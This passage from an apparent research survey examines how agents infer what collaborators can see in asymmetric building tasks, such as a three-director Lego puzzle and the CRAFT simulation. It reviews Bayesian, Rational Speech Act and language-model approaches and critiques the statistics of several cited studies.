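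A long block looks short from its end, so the two directors can see different things:

| The block | A's picture shows | B's picture shows | Chance that A says "short" and B says "long" | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | A short face | A short face | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Long, along A's wall | A long face | A short face | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Long, along B's wall | A short face | A long face | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.89 |

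Dividing each chance by their total, 0.91, gives the new probabilities. The agent is now 89% sure that the block is long and runs along B's wall.

A listener who thinks both directors are describing the whole block learns nothing about the block. If it is short, B made a mistake, and if it is long in either direction, A did. The chance of hearing both descriptions is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under each of the three options, so the probability of each stays at 1/3. This listener would conclude that one director was wrong, although probably neither was.

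In the example, A did not know the block's length before B spoke. A short face rules out a long block along A's wall but fits the other two options equally well, so A could give each of them only 50%. A's "short" was therefore no evidence that A believed the whole block was short, and an agent that recorded this as A's belief would be wrong. B knew the block's length and direction from the start, because a long face fits only one option, so B is the person to ask about it. Once B has spoken, A can reach 90% for the right answer, but only by realising that B means the same block.

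The 90% in this example is an assumption. An agent could instead calculate the likelihood from the Rational Speech Act model, but the result would depend on how it defined "short". If "short" were true only when the whole block is short, a literal listener who heard it would give a long block a probability of 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a director who could not rule out a long block would never say "short". As Scontras and colleagues point out, speakers in this version of the model never say anything that might be false for all they know. Real directors do say such things, so the agent should define "short" as "looks short from the speaker's side".

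If the agent is unsure how the directors are using the word, it can infer this too. Suppose it starts by treating two possibilities as equally likely: both directors are describing faces, or both are describing whole blocks. Averaged over the three options, directors who describe faces would produce this pair of remarks 30% of the time, and directors who describe whole blocks would produce it 9% of the time. The apparent contradiction therefore raises the probability that they are describing faces from 50% to 77%. A long block along B's wall is still by far the most likely option, at 76%.

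### Not knowing who holds which wall

So far, the agent has known which wall each director holds. In the puzzle it would have to infer this too. Suppose it knows that A and B hold walls 1 and 2, but not who holds which. If the block is long and runs along wall 1, the chance of the two remarks is 0.81 if B holds that wall and 0.01 if A does. The average is 0.41, and it is the same for wall 2. After hearing both directors, the agent gives 45% to a long block along wall 1, 45% to one along wall 2, and 10% to a short block. It is almost as sure as before that the block runs along B's wall, but it cannot place the block because it doesn't know which wall is B's.

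Other remarks can help. If something B said earlier had made it 80% likely that B held wall 2, the probability that the block runs along wall 2 would be 71%. There are six ways to assign three walls to three directors. In two of them, A and B hold the left and right walls, which share no corner in the pictures, so "short" and "long" would describe two different blocks and would not conflict.

This uncertainty should shrink during a session because each director keeps the same wall throughout, so every remark about any block is evidence about the same six arrangements. Asking the directors which side they have may not resolve the uncertainty early on, since nobody told them.

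### How people choose their words

An inference like this can go wrong if people don't speak as the agent assumes. *A Natural Language Corpus of Common Grounding under Continuous and Partially-Observable Context* (Udagawa and Aizawa, 2019) describes 6,760 conversations in which two people looked at overlapping parts of a field of dots. Each person saw seven dots of different sizes and shades of grey, and the pair had to agree on one that both could see. They succeeded 87% of the time when they shared six dots, 77% with five and 66% with four. Many called the darkest dot in their view "black" even if it was only dark grey. An agent that took "black" literally would look for the wrong shade and miss the clue that the speaker could see nothing darker. Lego colours are easier to name, but the meaning of "the long one" or "the tall bit" can also depend on the speaker's private picture.

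The 2021 paper *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue* describes an artificial speaker for this task that uses the Rational Speech Act model to choose descriptions its partner should be able to follow. The speaker cannot see the partner's dots, so it tests each description on its own view. This approximation still improved its messages.

Speakers also allow for what they cannot see. In *The division of labor in communication*, Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018) had 83 pairs play an online game in which one person told the other which object to click in a grid. In some rounds, curtains hid two cells from the speaker but not from the listener. If the speaker could see only one star, "the star" was enough to identify it when nothing was hidden. When there were curtains, speakers used an average of 1.25 more words, usually to add the star's texture or colour, because the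 listener might see another star.

Extra words in a director's request have two possible explanations. If a director asks for "the short green one", the basic model suggests that the director's picture also contains a long green block, because "short" would otherwise be unnecessary. But the director may have added "short" in case another director's picture contained a long one. An agent that ignored this second explanation would infer blocks that don't exist.

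Hawkins and colleagues add this kind of caution to the model by giving the speaker a mixture of two aims:

U = w · U(allowing for what the partner may see) + (1 − w) · U(own view only)

The weight w on the partner's view runs from 0 to 1. If considering that view took no effort, the best weight would be 1. With a moderate penalty for the effort, the best weights were 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the listener, so some neglect of the other person's view can be rational. In a comparison of scripted instructions from earlier Director Task experiments with unscripted speech, the scripted directors gave less information than listeners would expect, and listeners made fewer errors as they got used to this. Those experiments may therefore overstate how badly people take another's perspective in ordinary conversation.

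Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, found that a model in which people differ in how deeply they reason about each other predicted their data better than one in which everyone reasons alike. The improvement was clearest for listeners. An agent working with three directors may therefore need to learn separately how each of them talks.

### Learning from recorded games

Researchers can train a model on recordings to predict what someone knows, instead of specifying how people speak. This requires recordings for which the right answers are known. The previous attempts to score belief trackers on the Lego puzzle lacked such answers, but *MINDCRAFT* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021) had already shown how to collect them in the video game Minecraft.

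Two players had to make a target material by mining and combining blocks. Each had a recipe with some steps missing, and some of the tools they needed belonged to only one of them. They could communicate only by typing. Every 75 seconds, the game paused and both players answered three questions: whether one of them had made a certain material, whether that player knew how to make it, and what that player was making at the time. For each question, one player answered about themselves and the other guessed that answer. The dataset contains 100 games, with an average length of 7 minutes 23 seconds.

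Bara and colleagues then trained neural networks to take the place of the player who was guessing. The networks received that player's recipe along with the video, the chat or both. Their F1 scores for predicting whether the partner knew a step were 0.46 to 0.49, and including the chat made little difference. They could hardly tell what the partner was making, but that question had 21 possible answers, while the others had only three each.

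The same group extended this work in *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (Bara, Ma and colleagues, 2023). They added 60 games and labelled each message with its purpose, or "dialogue move", such as asking how to make a particular material. A player who asks how to make yellow wool probably doesn't know, and a network that first learned to recognise such moves predicted its partner's answers better. The table compares the F1 scores.

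| Prediction | 2021 networks | Best 2023 network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the partner knows a step | 0.46–0.49 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Whether the partner has made a material | 0.40–0.54 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| What the partner is making now | 0.05–0.09 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

The 2023 network judged what the partner knew as well as people did, but people often misjudged each other's knowledge, even after playing together for several minutes. A robot that matches them would still need to check what its partner knows.

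The 2023 study also included a harder task. A complete plan is a set of links between materials, and each player has only some of them. Given one player's plan and the game so far, the network had to predict which links that player lacked and which the partner lacked. It scored 71 to 75 out of 100 for the partner's missing links, but only 17 to 21 for the player's own.

The difference makes sense given how many links the network has to consider in each task. To find what the partner lacks, it only has to decide whether the partner has each link in its own player's plan. To find what its own player lacks, it has to consider every possible link, and with ten materials there are 90. The higher score is also hard to interpret without knowing how many links were missing. If the partner lacked half of them, always answering "missing" would score 67.

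Bara and colleagues suggest that an agent should tell its partner what the partner seems to be missing and ask about gaps in its own knowledge. A director could do both in the Lego puzzle. A builder has no picture to compare with anyone else's, so it faces only the harder problem. The study also covered only pairs, each with a single correct plan, and its networks relied on BERT and other technology that is now old.

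### Language models as the likelihood

Newer methods often keep Bayes' rule but use a language model to estimate how well someone's words or actions fit each possibility. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant that infers a person's goal by combining evidence from their actions and instructions. For actions, it uses inverse planning, which means finding the goals that would make those actions sensible. For instructions, it uses a language model to estimate how likely the person would be to say those words if they had a given goal.

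Combining actions with instructions helps when a request is vague, because a person's actions can show what their words leave out. In a grid of locked doors and in a simulated home, CLIPS identified goals much more accurately than GPT-4V, a 2023 model, and than methods that used only actions or took instructions literally. Its conclusions also closely matched those of human judges. To adapt this approach to the Lego puzzle, researchers would replace the possible goals with possible pictures.

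Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with a real robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*. A person and the robot took turns building one structure from nine pieces, in a space four units wide, deep and high. They sat on opposite sides, and each had a private picture of how the structure should look from its own side. They could talk, and the structure had to match both pictures.

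The robot kept a probability for each picture the person might have. A language model, GPT-5.4 nano, predicted what a person with each picture would do. The model then compared its predictions with what the person had done, and the result served as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The robot used the updated probabilities to plan its next move and to interpret what the person said. An ordinary program checked that each move was physically possible.

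Five people each worked with three versions of the robot. They finished in an average of 5.2 steps with the full version and 6.4 with an otherwise identical version that didn't estimate the person's picture. The third version used a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and four of the five people gave up on it in frustration. In simulation, two copies of that policy had succeeded in all ten attempts, so it had probably learned behavior that worked only with a partner like itself.

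A difference of 1.2 steps among five people is weak evidence that the inference helped. The robot's problem was also easy: it chose among only four pictures, one of which was always right, and updated its probabilities just twice in a typical session. On average, the probability it gave the correct picture rose with each update. These results show that the method can work on a building task with private pictures, but not how well it would work with a longer list of pictures or with three directors.

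Other systems borrow the structure of Bayesian inference without calculating probabilities. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, introduce CoBel-World, in which language models control agents that share household tasks. Each agent keeps beliefs in a fixed notation with two levels:

Alice BEL (Bob HOLD banana)

Alice BEL (Bob BEL (apple IN bedroom))

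The first means that Alice believes Bob is holding a banana, and the second means that she believes Bob believes the apple is in the bedroom. After each observation or message, the language model updates both levels of belief. It then predicts what the other agent will do next and sends a message only if their plans seem likely to conflict, such as when both agents plan to search the same room.

Wang and colleagues tested CoBel-World with Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o on two simulated household benchmarks. On average, the agents used 64 to 79% fewer words and word fragments in their messages than the strongest competing method and completed tasks 4 to 28% more efficiently. Reasoning about the partner mattered much more than the notation on one benchmark, where agents using GPT-4o needed 52 steps with the full system, 55 with beliefs written in ordinary language instead, and 68 without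 the updates and predictions.

CoBel-World would handle the corner block badly, however. When Bob reports an apple in the bedroom, Alice records that Bob believes it is there, which is reasonable because Bob saw the whole apple. By the same method, an agent would record that A believes the block is short. The notation cannot express "50% short, 50% long along B's wall", so the record would omit that A could not tell the block's length. The system also works from text descriptions of each scene, and a language model error can leave a false belief in the record that affects later decisions.

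Predicting a partner's actions may not help. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, tested four language models on 1,000 household tasks in which two agents could not send each other messages. Asking an agent to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. Letting the agent see what its partner was doing reduced wasted effort for all four models.

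These results don't necessarily contradict those for CoBel-World, whose agents could talk and used their predictions to decide what to say. Poor predictions may also explain some of the harm. Even with complete knowledge of the house, the two Llama models tested predicted the wrong type of action for their partner more than half the time. An agent that treats a poor guess about its partner as fact could easily do worse than one that makes no guess.

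### What exact inference costs

Bayes' rule requires a list of possibilities, which is enormous for a whole structure. The three pictures in the Lego puzzle together show seven of the nine positions in each layer, or 21 in all. If every block were square and one of five colours, there would be 5²¹ possible arrangements, about 480 trillion. Rectangular blocks complicate matters further. Even a single wall of nine squares has nearly two million possibilities, and a method that consults a language model about each one would be too slow for conversation.

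An agent can shorten the list by considering one block at a time, as in the corner example. Each block then adds to the number of possibilities instead of multiplying it. But the agent loses some information, because a long block occupies two positions and the blocks on different layers have to fit together. The agent can also consider only a few complete pictures, as the robot in the two-person task did. But Bayes' rule can never raise the probability of a picture that isn't on the list, so if the true picture is missing, the agent may become confident in whichever wrong one fits best.

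A third option, described by Scontras and colleagues, is a speaker who samples one possibility at random and describes it, instead of averaging over everything that might be true. This takes much less computation when there are many possibilities, and it also changes the predictions. In the corner example, A would imagine a short block half the time and call it "short", even if the word had to describe the whole block.

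Planning adds to the computation required. To choose the best action, an agent would have to consider how every possible move or remark might change what everyone believes, and what they would do as a result. Mangalindan and colleagues explain that exact methods for this are impractical for all but small problems. Even calculating how likely a person's move is can mean solving a separate planning problem for each view that person might have, so the researchers used a language model to estimate the likelihood.

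Modeling beliefs about beliefs takes even more computation. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026), which presents memo, a programming language for such models, gives an example. Zoe runs into Ali at a bar and concludes that he probably works nearby. The next day, she chooses another bar where she might meet him. To predict her choice, a program must run her inference about Ali inside its own. A single Bayesian network, the standard diagram of which facts depend on which, cannot represent this nested inference.

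Each level of nested belief multiplies the number of combinations an agent has to consider. Suppose the agent has a shortlist of 100 possible pictures for each director. To infer Director A's picture from a remark, it calculates 100 likelihoods. If the remark also depends on what A thinks Director B can see, the agent has to consider 100 pictures for B for each of A's, which makes 10,000 combinations. If the remark depends on what A thinks B thinks Director C can see, there are a million combinations.

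Researchers usually avoid this by limiting the number of levels or the length of the conversation. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022) notes that models in which speakers and listeners reason about each other had mostly covered single remarks, and that methods for longer conversations often left out the higher levels. Some later work has tried to handle longer exchanges. For example, *CRAFT* (2026) cites a 2025 method, the Collaborative Rational Speech Act, that applies the model to conversations with several turns.

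Leaving out a few levels may do little harm when the aim is to predict what people say. Scontras and colleagues report that adding a level often has the same effect as raising α, so the two are hard to tell apart in experiments. But some situations in the puzzle need the extra level. Suppose Director 2 sees a new green block and thinks the builder guessed, when Director 1 had quietly asked for it. CoBel-World's two levels can record that Director 2 believes the block is wrong, but not that Director 2 is mistaken about what the builder knows, which the agent would need to clear up.

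## Language models as instructors and builders

An agent that has worked out what its teammates know must still give them usable instructions or carry out theirs. Two studies from 2026 used CRAFT, the text-only simulation of the Lego puzzle, to test how well language models do this when they play all three directors and the builder. CRAFT presents the pictures and the board as written lists, so the results concern only language and spatial reasoning.

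### How the simulation works

CRAFT seats Director 1 on the builder's left, Director 2 opposite and Director 3 on the right. Each director sees the wall on their own side, so Director 2 shares one corner with Director 1 and another with Director 3. As in the human puzzle, a long block looks long only to a director who can see both halves.

The simulation reverses left and right for two of the directors. When someone faces the builder across a table, their left is the builder's right, but the prompts put Director 2's left on the builder's left. Director 3's picture has the same error. The directors and the builder all receive the same convention, so the error doesn't affect a model that follows its prompt, but a model that works out the view from the seating plan will get left and right wrong by that convention.

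In each turn, one to three randomly chosen directors speak. Each writes private reasoning and then a public message. The directors can read everything said so far by any director, but the builder reads only the messages from the current turn. The builder then places a block, removes one or asks a question.

The builder also receives a list of up to five moves that a program has checked against the target, with instructions to pick the one that a director seems to be describing. Every move on the list brings the board closer to the target, so a builder that ignored the directors and always took the first move would never make a mistake. However, an empty board can have more than five correct first moves, so a director may ask for a correct block that isn't on the list.

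The centre of the structure and the middle of the side nearest the builder appear in no director's picture. CRAFT's appendix describes Director 2 as able to see both positions, but the coordinates of Director 2's wall include neither, and the builder is told that no director can see them. Each position can hold up to two blocks. The 20 test structures averaged 23.2 blocks, counting a long block as two, and 21 of those are always in visible positions. The pictures therefore determine about 91% of an average structure and 84% of the largest ones. A builder could complete more than this by guessing or by taking moves from the list that no director had described. The best team completed only 72%, so the hidden blocks don't explain the low scores.

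### A listener who hears all three directors

CRAFT's designers extend the Rational Speech Act model to several speakers. Each director should choose words for a joint listener, who hears all three directors before deciding what they mean. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the messages and z is the move they should lead to, the listener's belief in z is

L(z | u₁, u₂, u₃) ∝ exp(λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + λ₃R₃)

Rᵢ measures how much director i's message helps turn the current board into the target, and λᵢ is the weight the listener gives that director. The best set of messages is one that the directors would plausibly produce and that leads this listener to the right move.

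The idea suits the corner block that looked short to one director and long to another, because the builder needed both descriptions to place it. But the formula adds up three rewards that each depend on a single director's message, so each director could solve their part of the problem without considering what the others say. If Director 2 repeats what Director 1 has just said about their shared corner, the repetition earns as much reward as new information would.

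### Better messages and less progress

CRAFT tested 15 models as directors, always with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the builder. Every game began with an empty board and lasted 20 turns. A structure can need 12 to 25 moves, depending on how many of its blocks are long, so the models had little time to correct mistakes.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the directors by answering questions about their reasoning and messages, such as whether the reasoning correctly identified a missing block and whether the messages added anything new. In the table, progress is the average of three measures, from 0 to 1, of how well the final board matched the target. The remove gap is the share of turns in which the team tried to remove a block, minus the share in which it needed to.

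| Director model | Progress | Reasoning | Messages | Remove gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.675 | 0.669 | 0.237 | 0.018 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.792 | 0.706 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.333 | 0.741 | 0.632 | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.312 | 0.937 | 0.787 | 0.388 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.285 | 0.910 | 0.775 | 0.265 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.257 | 0.932 | 0.757 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.257 | 0.819 | 0.597 | 0.467 |
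| Mistral 7B | 0.631 | 0.716 | 0.555 | −0.124 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.612 | 0.753 | 0.530 | −0.116 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.586 | 0.744 | 0.491 | 0.080 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.578 | 0.673 | 0.507 | −0.084 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.557 | 0.745 | 0.503 | 0.047 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.476 | 0.748 | 0.523 | 0.229 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.419 | 0.142 | 0.334 | −0.275 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.339 | 0.742 | 0.571 | 0.374 |

The first seven models are proprietary, and CRAFT calls them frontier models, although most were the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. They averaged 0.829 for reasoning and 0.642 for messages, compared with 0.658 and 0.502 for the eight open models. However, they averaged 0.387 for progress, while the open models averaged 0.525. GPT-4.1-mini scored highest for both reasoning and messages but made less than half as much progress as Gemini 3 Flash, which had the lowest message score of all.

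The designers distinguish four ways directors can fail. A director can pick the wrong block, send a redundant or ambiguous message, or leave out something it had worked out privately. Directors can also fail as a group, when each message is reasonable but the messages together don't identify a correct move. By the designers' definition, directors are at fault whenever the list had a correct move and the builder didn't take one.

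That definition is harsh on the directors, because the builder often made errors of its own. When the list included a correct move, the builder took one in 40 to 82% of turns, depending on the director model. With 13 of the 15 models, its most common error was choosing the wrong layer. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked for a small green block on the "second level" of a pile that already held two blocks, and the builder tried to put it on the middle layer. The builder doesn't need a director to specify the layer, because a new block can only go on top of a pile. Its prompt instructs it to work out the layer from the board and never to trust a director's version.

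The builder, GPT-4o-mini, could also have asked for clarification, but it usually guessed, and the directors were blamed when it guessed wrong. It requested clarification at most once with each director model, in roughly 400 turns, whereas the human builders in Clark and Krych's study constantly checked placements by holding a block over a spot.

Models did much better in *AsymPuzl*, a simpler task in which two agents each see half the information about a symbolic puzzle. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0, both from 2025, reliably solved it by sharing all their information within two turns. CRAFT discourages this strategy because it prompts directors to focus on one or a few steps, and its builder cannot see messages from earlier turns. CRAFT's low scores may therefore be due as much to these restrictions on communication as to the three-dimensional structure.

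### Did careful directors ask for too many removals?

CRAFT attributes the proprietary models' poor progress to removals. Correcting a wrong block beneath two right ones takes six turns, nearly a third of the game, because the builder needs three to remove the pile and three to rebuild it. The paper argues that stronger directors make better use of what only they can see, find more errors there and ask for more corrections. With three directors asking for corrections, the turns run out.

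The designers' evidence is a mediation analysis, which tests whether one factor affects an outcome through another. Across the 15 models, the score for using one's unique view explained 33% of the variation in progress, and directors with higher scores made less progress. The remove gap explained 61%, and the two together explained 63%. Because the view score added only two percentage points to what the gap explained, the designers conclude that the score's whole effect came through removals.

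Fifteen models are too few for that conclusion. After allowing for the remove gap, the correlation between the view score and progress was −0.247, but with 15 models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.3. The designers also report a correlation of −0.97 between the gap and progress among the proprietary models. Their p-value of 0.006 fits a sample of five, but the table's figures for all seven proprietary models give a correlation of −0.93. The gaps are also reported inconsistently, with Llama 3 8B's given as 0.080 in one place and −0.057 in another.

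A strong correlation between removals and progress is also unsurprising, because a turn spent on an unnecessary removal cannot add a block. The gap therefore partly measures the lack of progress it is supposed to explain.

The timing also fits the account poorly. With GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as directors, the excess removals began in the first three turns. The board was empty in the first turn and held at most two blocks by the third, so a careful director would have found almost nothing to correct.

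The builder, GPT-4o-mini, may have attempted some of the removals without being asked. The published rates count every move it attempted as a request from the directors. When VanderHoeven and colleagues later tried GPT-4o-mini as a builder in the same simulation, it sometimes spent an entire game placing and removing the same block, and they chose GPT-4.1-mini for their main experiments instead.

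Another possible explanation is the list of verified moves. A builder that hears little of use can still pick a good move from the list, but a detailed request for something else may draw it away. It is prompted to follow the most specific instruction when all three directors disagree. More specific messages tended to go with less progress (r = −0.51). Gemini 3 Flash, the most successful director, sometimes sent messages that were cut off or missing, which could also explain why its messages scored low. Running the games with silent directors would show how much progress the list produces by itself, but CRAFT doesn't report such a test.

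The grades are also uncertain. No person checked them, and the designers validated GPT-4o-mini only against GPT-4o. The two models' agreement, measured by a weighted kappa, averaged only 0.28 for reasoning and 0.40 for messages. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) found that many models are much better at judging whether language suits its context than at producing language that does. This makes a language model more plausible as a judge, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini can tell whether a director has understood a three-dimensional board.

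The proprietary models could also write up to 2,000 or 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per reply, while the open models were limited to 512. A longer explanation is more likely to mention the right block, so the higher limit may have raised the proprietary models' reasoning scores, but it doesn't explain why those models made less progress.

One group-level grade did rise with progress (r = 0.67). It recorded whether the directors' messages together contained enough information for a rational builder to choose a correct move. The joint listener should predict this correlation, but the judge also saw the builder's explanation of its move. A judge who knows that the builder understood is more likely to find the messages sufficient.

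### When can a builder act on an instruction?

In July 2026, VanderHoeven and colleagues used CRAFT to test a more general theory of what makes an instruction usable. They started from the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 account of conversation, which holds that people cooperate by following four maxims:

- Quality: say what you believe to be true.
- Relation: say what is relevant.
- Quantity: say as much as the listener needs and no more.
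- Manner: be clear and unambiguous.

Let U be the set of claims an instruction makes, D the claims that the speaker's private picture supports, and W the claims already true of the board. The theory says that a builder can fully act on the instruction only if it meets two conditions:

1. Every claim in U is also in D, and at least one is not in W.
2. |U ∩ D| / |U ∪ (D − W)| = 1.

The first half of condition 1 is the maxim of quality, and the second is the maxim of relation. If a director describes a block that isn't in the picture, or one already in place, the builder has nothing useful to do. Condition 2 covers quantity and manner. The fraction drops below 1 when the instruction leaves something out or has a possible meaning that doesn't match the picture. VanderHoeven and colleagues treat condition 2 as a matter of degree because a capable listener can often work out what a clumsy instruction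 means but can't correct a false one.

Condition 2 requires more than any normal instruction provides. Suppose the bottom row of Director 1's picture is blue, green, red, and only the blue block is in place. Ignoring the upper layers, D − W contains the green and red blocks. If Director 1 says that the green block goes in the middle, the fraction is 1/2, although the instruction is clear and the builder can only place one block at a time. Adding that the blue block is on the left, which everyone can see, raises it to 2/3. To reach 1, the director would have to describe everything still missing from the wall. A refinement in the appendix excludes whatever the director has said in earlier turns, but the director would still have to mention everything else at once.

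VanderHoeven and colleagues prove that breaking any maxim violates one of the conditions. The proof is short because they define the maxims using the same sets as the conditions. The definitions also overlap, because "padding", which should mean saying too much, covers only claims the picture doesn't support, and those already break the maxim of quality.

A move fails in CRAFT when it is physically impossible, such as placing a block with nothing beneath it. If a director says "blue" when the picture shows green, the builder can still legally place a blue block. So the theory's prediction that false or irrelevant instructions lead to failed moves, while wordy or ambiguous ones lead to legal but wrong moves, doesn't quite follow either.

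### What private pictures cost

To measure the effect of private information, VanderHoeven and colleagues also ran games in which nothing was private. They used 20 new structures and started from boards that were empty or already had one wall, one layer or two layers. On average, about 30% of the structure was in place at the start. The table shows how many percentage points of the structure each team added in 20 turns, with the same model in every role.

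| Condition | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| One builder with all three pictures and no directors | 62.4 | 63.5 | 62.9 |
| Directors and a builder who all see all three pictures | 10.1 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| Directors with private pictures | 5.8 | 6.5 | not reported |

The lone builder finished with 92 to 93% of the structure complete, so these models could build when they had enough help. Adding directors cut the gain by about three-quarters or more, even though the builder could see every picture itself. VanderHoeven and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy communication.

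However, the lone builder also received three verified moves every turn, based on the real target, while the builders who worked with directors had to choose among instructions with the help of a tool that tests moves. The verified moves alone might therefore explain most of the drop. The study has no condition in which a lone builder gets the pictures without the verified moves, so it cannot separate the effects of the two.

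The comparison between shared and private pictures is fairer because the team and its tools stay the same. GPT-4.1-mini lost 4.3 points with private pictures, which is less than the standard error of its shared-picture result alone (4.6). GPT-5.4-mini lost 9.6 points, which is better evidence that private pictures made the task harder.

With shared pictures, GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest model in the study, did slightly worse than GPT-5.4-mini. Luna is a small model, so the study does not show what the larger models of late 2026 could do.

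### The tool that tests moves

Before building, the builder could use a tool that tried each director's instruction and estimated how it would affect the structure's completion. The builder then made the move with the best result. VanderHoeven and colleagues present the tool as an approximation of a pragmatic listener.

The tool appears to use the hidden target, which no listener should have access to. CRAFT defines progress by how well the board matches the target. The tool's prompt requires the builder to choose the move with the highest "progress" value and forbids removals that the tool marks as wrong for the structure. The tool can hardly produce these values without consulting the target, and if it does, the builder is learning the answer by trial and error.

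VanderHoeven and colleagues tested the tool with three prompts for the builder: the standard one, one that told it to take messages literally, and a pragmatic one that asked which director had been most informative and whether anything was misleading, off topic or unclear. The results below are average gains, in percentage points, across 40 games with private pictures.

| Directors and builder | Prompt | With the tool | Without the tool |
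|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini directors, GPT-4.1-mini builder | Standard | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| | Literal | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| | Pragmatic | 8.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini directors, GPT-4.1-mini builder | Standard | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| | Literal | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| | Pragmatic | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini directors, GPT-5.4-mini builder | Standard | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| | Literal | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| | Pragmatic | 8.3 | 2.5 |

One small block counts for about four percentage points, so even the best team added only about two blocks overall in 20 turns. The tool helped in all nine rows, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. If the tool draws on the target, though, this shows only that models build better when they are told which moves are right.

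The benefit of the pragmatic prompt is much less certain. The prompt raised the gain from 5.8 to 8.7 points when teams had the tool and used GPT-4.1-mini in every role, a borderline significant increase (p ≈ 0.05). It made almost no difference with GPT-5.4-mini directors and the same builder (p ≈ 0.74). VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4-mini's instructions are already clear enough for a literal listener. Without the tool, the pragmatic prompt did slightly worse than the standard one in all three teams.

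The advantage of thinking pragmatically also depended on how the prompt was worded, although the tool helped with every wording. In a smaller test with one structure for each starting board, a second version of the pragmatic prompt beat its literal counterpart 6.8 points to 4.5, while a third lost 4.8 to 9.3.

### Which faults did the most harm

The small average gains include both games in which teams built steadily and games in which they dismantled correct work. GPT-4.1-mini played every role, with the tool available, in 200 games run to generate training data. In these games, teams gained 28 points when they started with an empty board but lost 4.9 when they started with two finished layers.

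Part of the problem was that directors often kept giving instructions after their own walls were complete, which breaks the maxim of relation. In such turns, a GPT-4.1-mini builder's move succeeded 73% of the time when it followed someone else, but only 48% when it followed the director with the finished wall. For GPT-5.4-mini, the rates were 82% and 65%. The simulation's design encourages this mistake, because the directors' prompt always asks for an instruction and includes no guidance on what to do once a wall is finished.

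Instructions with the right colour, size and layer were more likely to produce a successful move, as the theory predicts for quality. The number of accurate details was much more weakly related to correctness, which VanderHoeven and colleagues scored from 0 to 6 by how well each move served the task. The correlation was only about 0.06 with either builder. Message length was almost unrelated to the score. Giving two instructions in one turn, the study's test of manner, had virtually no effect.

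They rank quality as the most damaging maxim to break, followed by relation, quantity and manner. The ranking is based on statistical significance, which depends on the number of moves as well as the size of the effect, so it doesn't establish that false instructions did more damage than irrelevant ones.

The choice of builder affected the number of failures more than the number of good moves. Across all the experiments, 23% of GPT-4.1-mini's moves scored in the lowest range, compared with 9% of GPT-5.4-mini's. In the highest range, the two were almost equal, at 25% and 26%. The newer model was better at finding a legal move when given a poor instruction, but that move was seldom the intended one.

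### Training directors to give better instructions

VanderHoeven and colleagues also trained small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to be better directors. They collected 6,201 pairs of messages from the 200 games, each pairing the message the builder had acted on with another from the same turn. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the messages the builder acted on. Two other methods, DPO and IPO, train it to prefer each of those messages to the other message in the pair.

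With a GPT-5.4-mini builder, the effects on building were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. With a GPT-4.1-mini builder, fine-tuning often made the directors slightly worse, and DPO improved them again in some conditions. A Llama model trained with IPO repeatedly gave instructions to place and then remove the same few blocks. The training examples came from teams of GPT-4.1-mini, which may be why the effects were larger with that builder.

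Model judges rated the trained directors much higher. In a sample of ten games, GPT-4.1-mini rated the details in Qwen3.5-9B's messages 57% accurate before training and 96% accurate after IPO. GPT-5.4-mini, judging the same kind of sample, gave 54% and 79%. The judges disagreed most about layers. For the model trained with IPO, one judge rated the layer correct in 90% of messages and the other in 49%. A short program could check the layer against the target and the board.

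## Detecting misunderstandings and deciding when to interrupt

A director can give a true, relevant and clear instruction and still mislead the builder, because the same words can mean different things to people who see different things. Both people may miss the misunderstanding. An agent that tracks what each person can see might notice it, but then has to decide whether it is worth interrupting for.

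### Two vans with one name

In the Map Task, a giver describes a route to a follower whose map is slightly different. Some of the differences are designed to make the two misunderstand each other without noticing at first. In one pair of maps, the giver's shows two parked vans and the follower's shows only the lower one. The giver says to go to the parked van, meaning the upper one. The follower agrees and heads for the bottom of the map until the giver objects. Only the giver could have foreseen the problem, because nothing on the follower's map suggests a second van.

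Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, measured how often misunderstandings happen in conversations between two people. They used GPT-5 to label how each person understood every reference to a landmark in 128 conversations. Both people had the same landmark in mind for 72% of the 13,077 references, and for 26% they hadn't yet settled on one. For the other 239 references, or 1.8%, they had different landmarks in mind.

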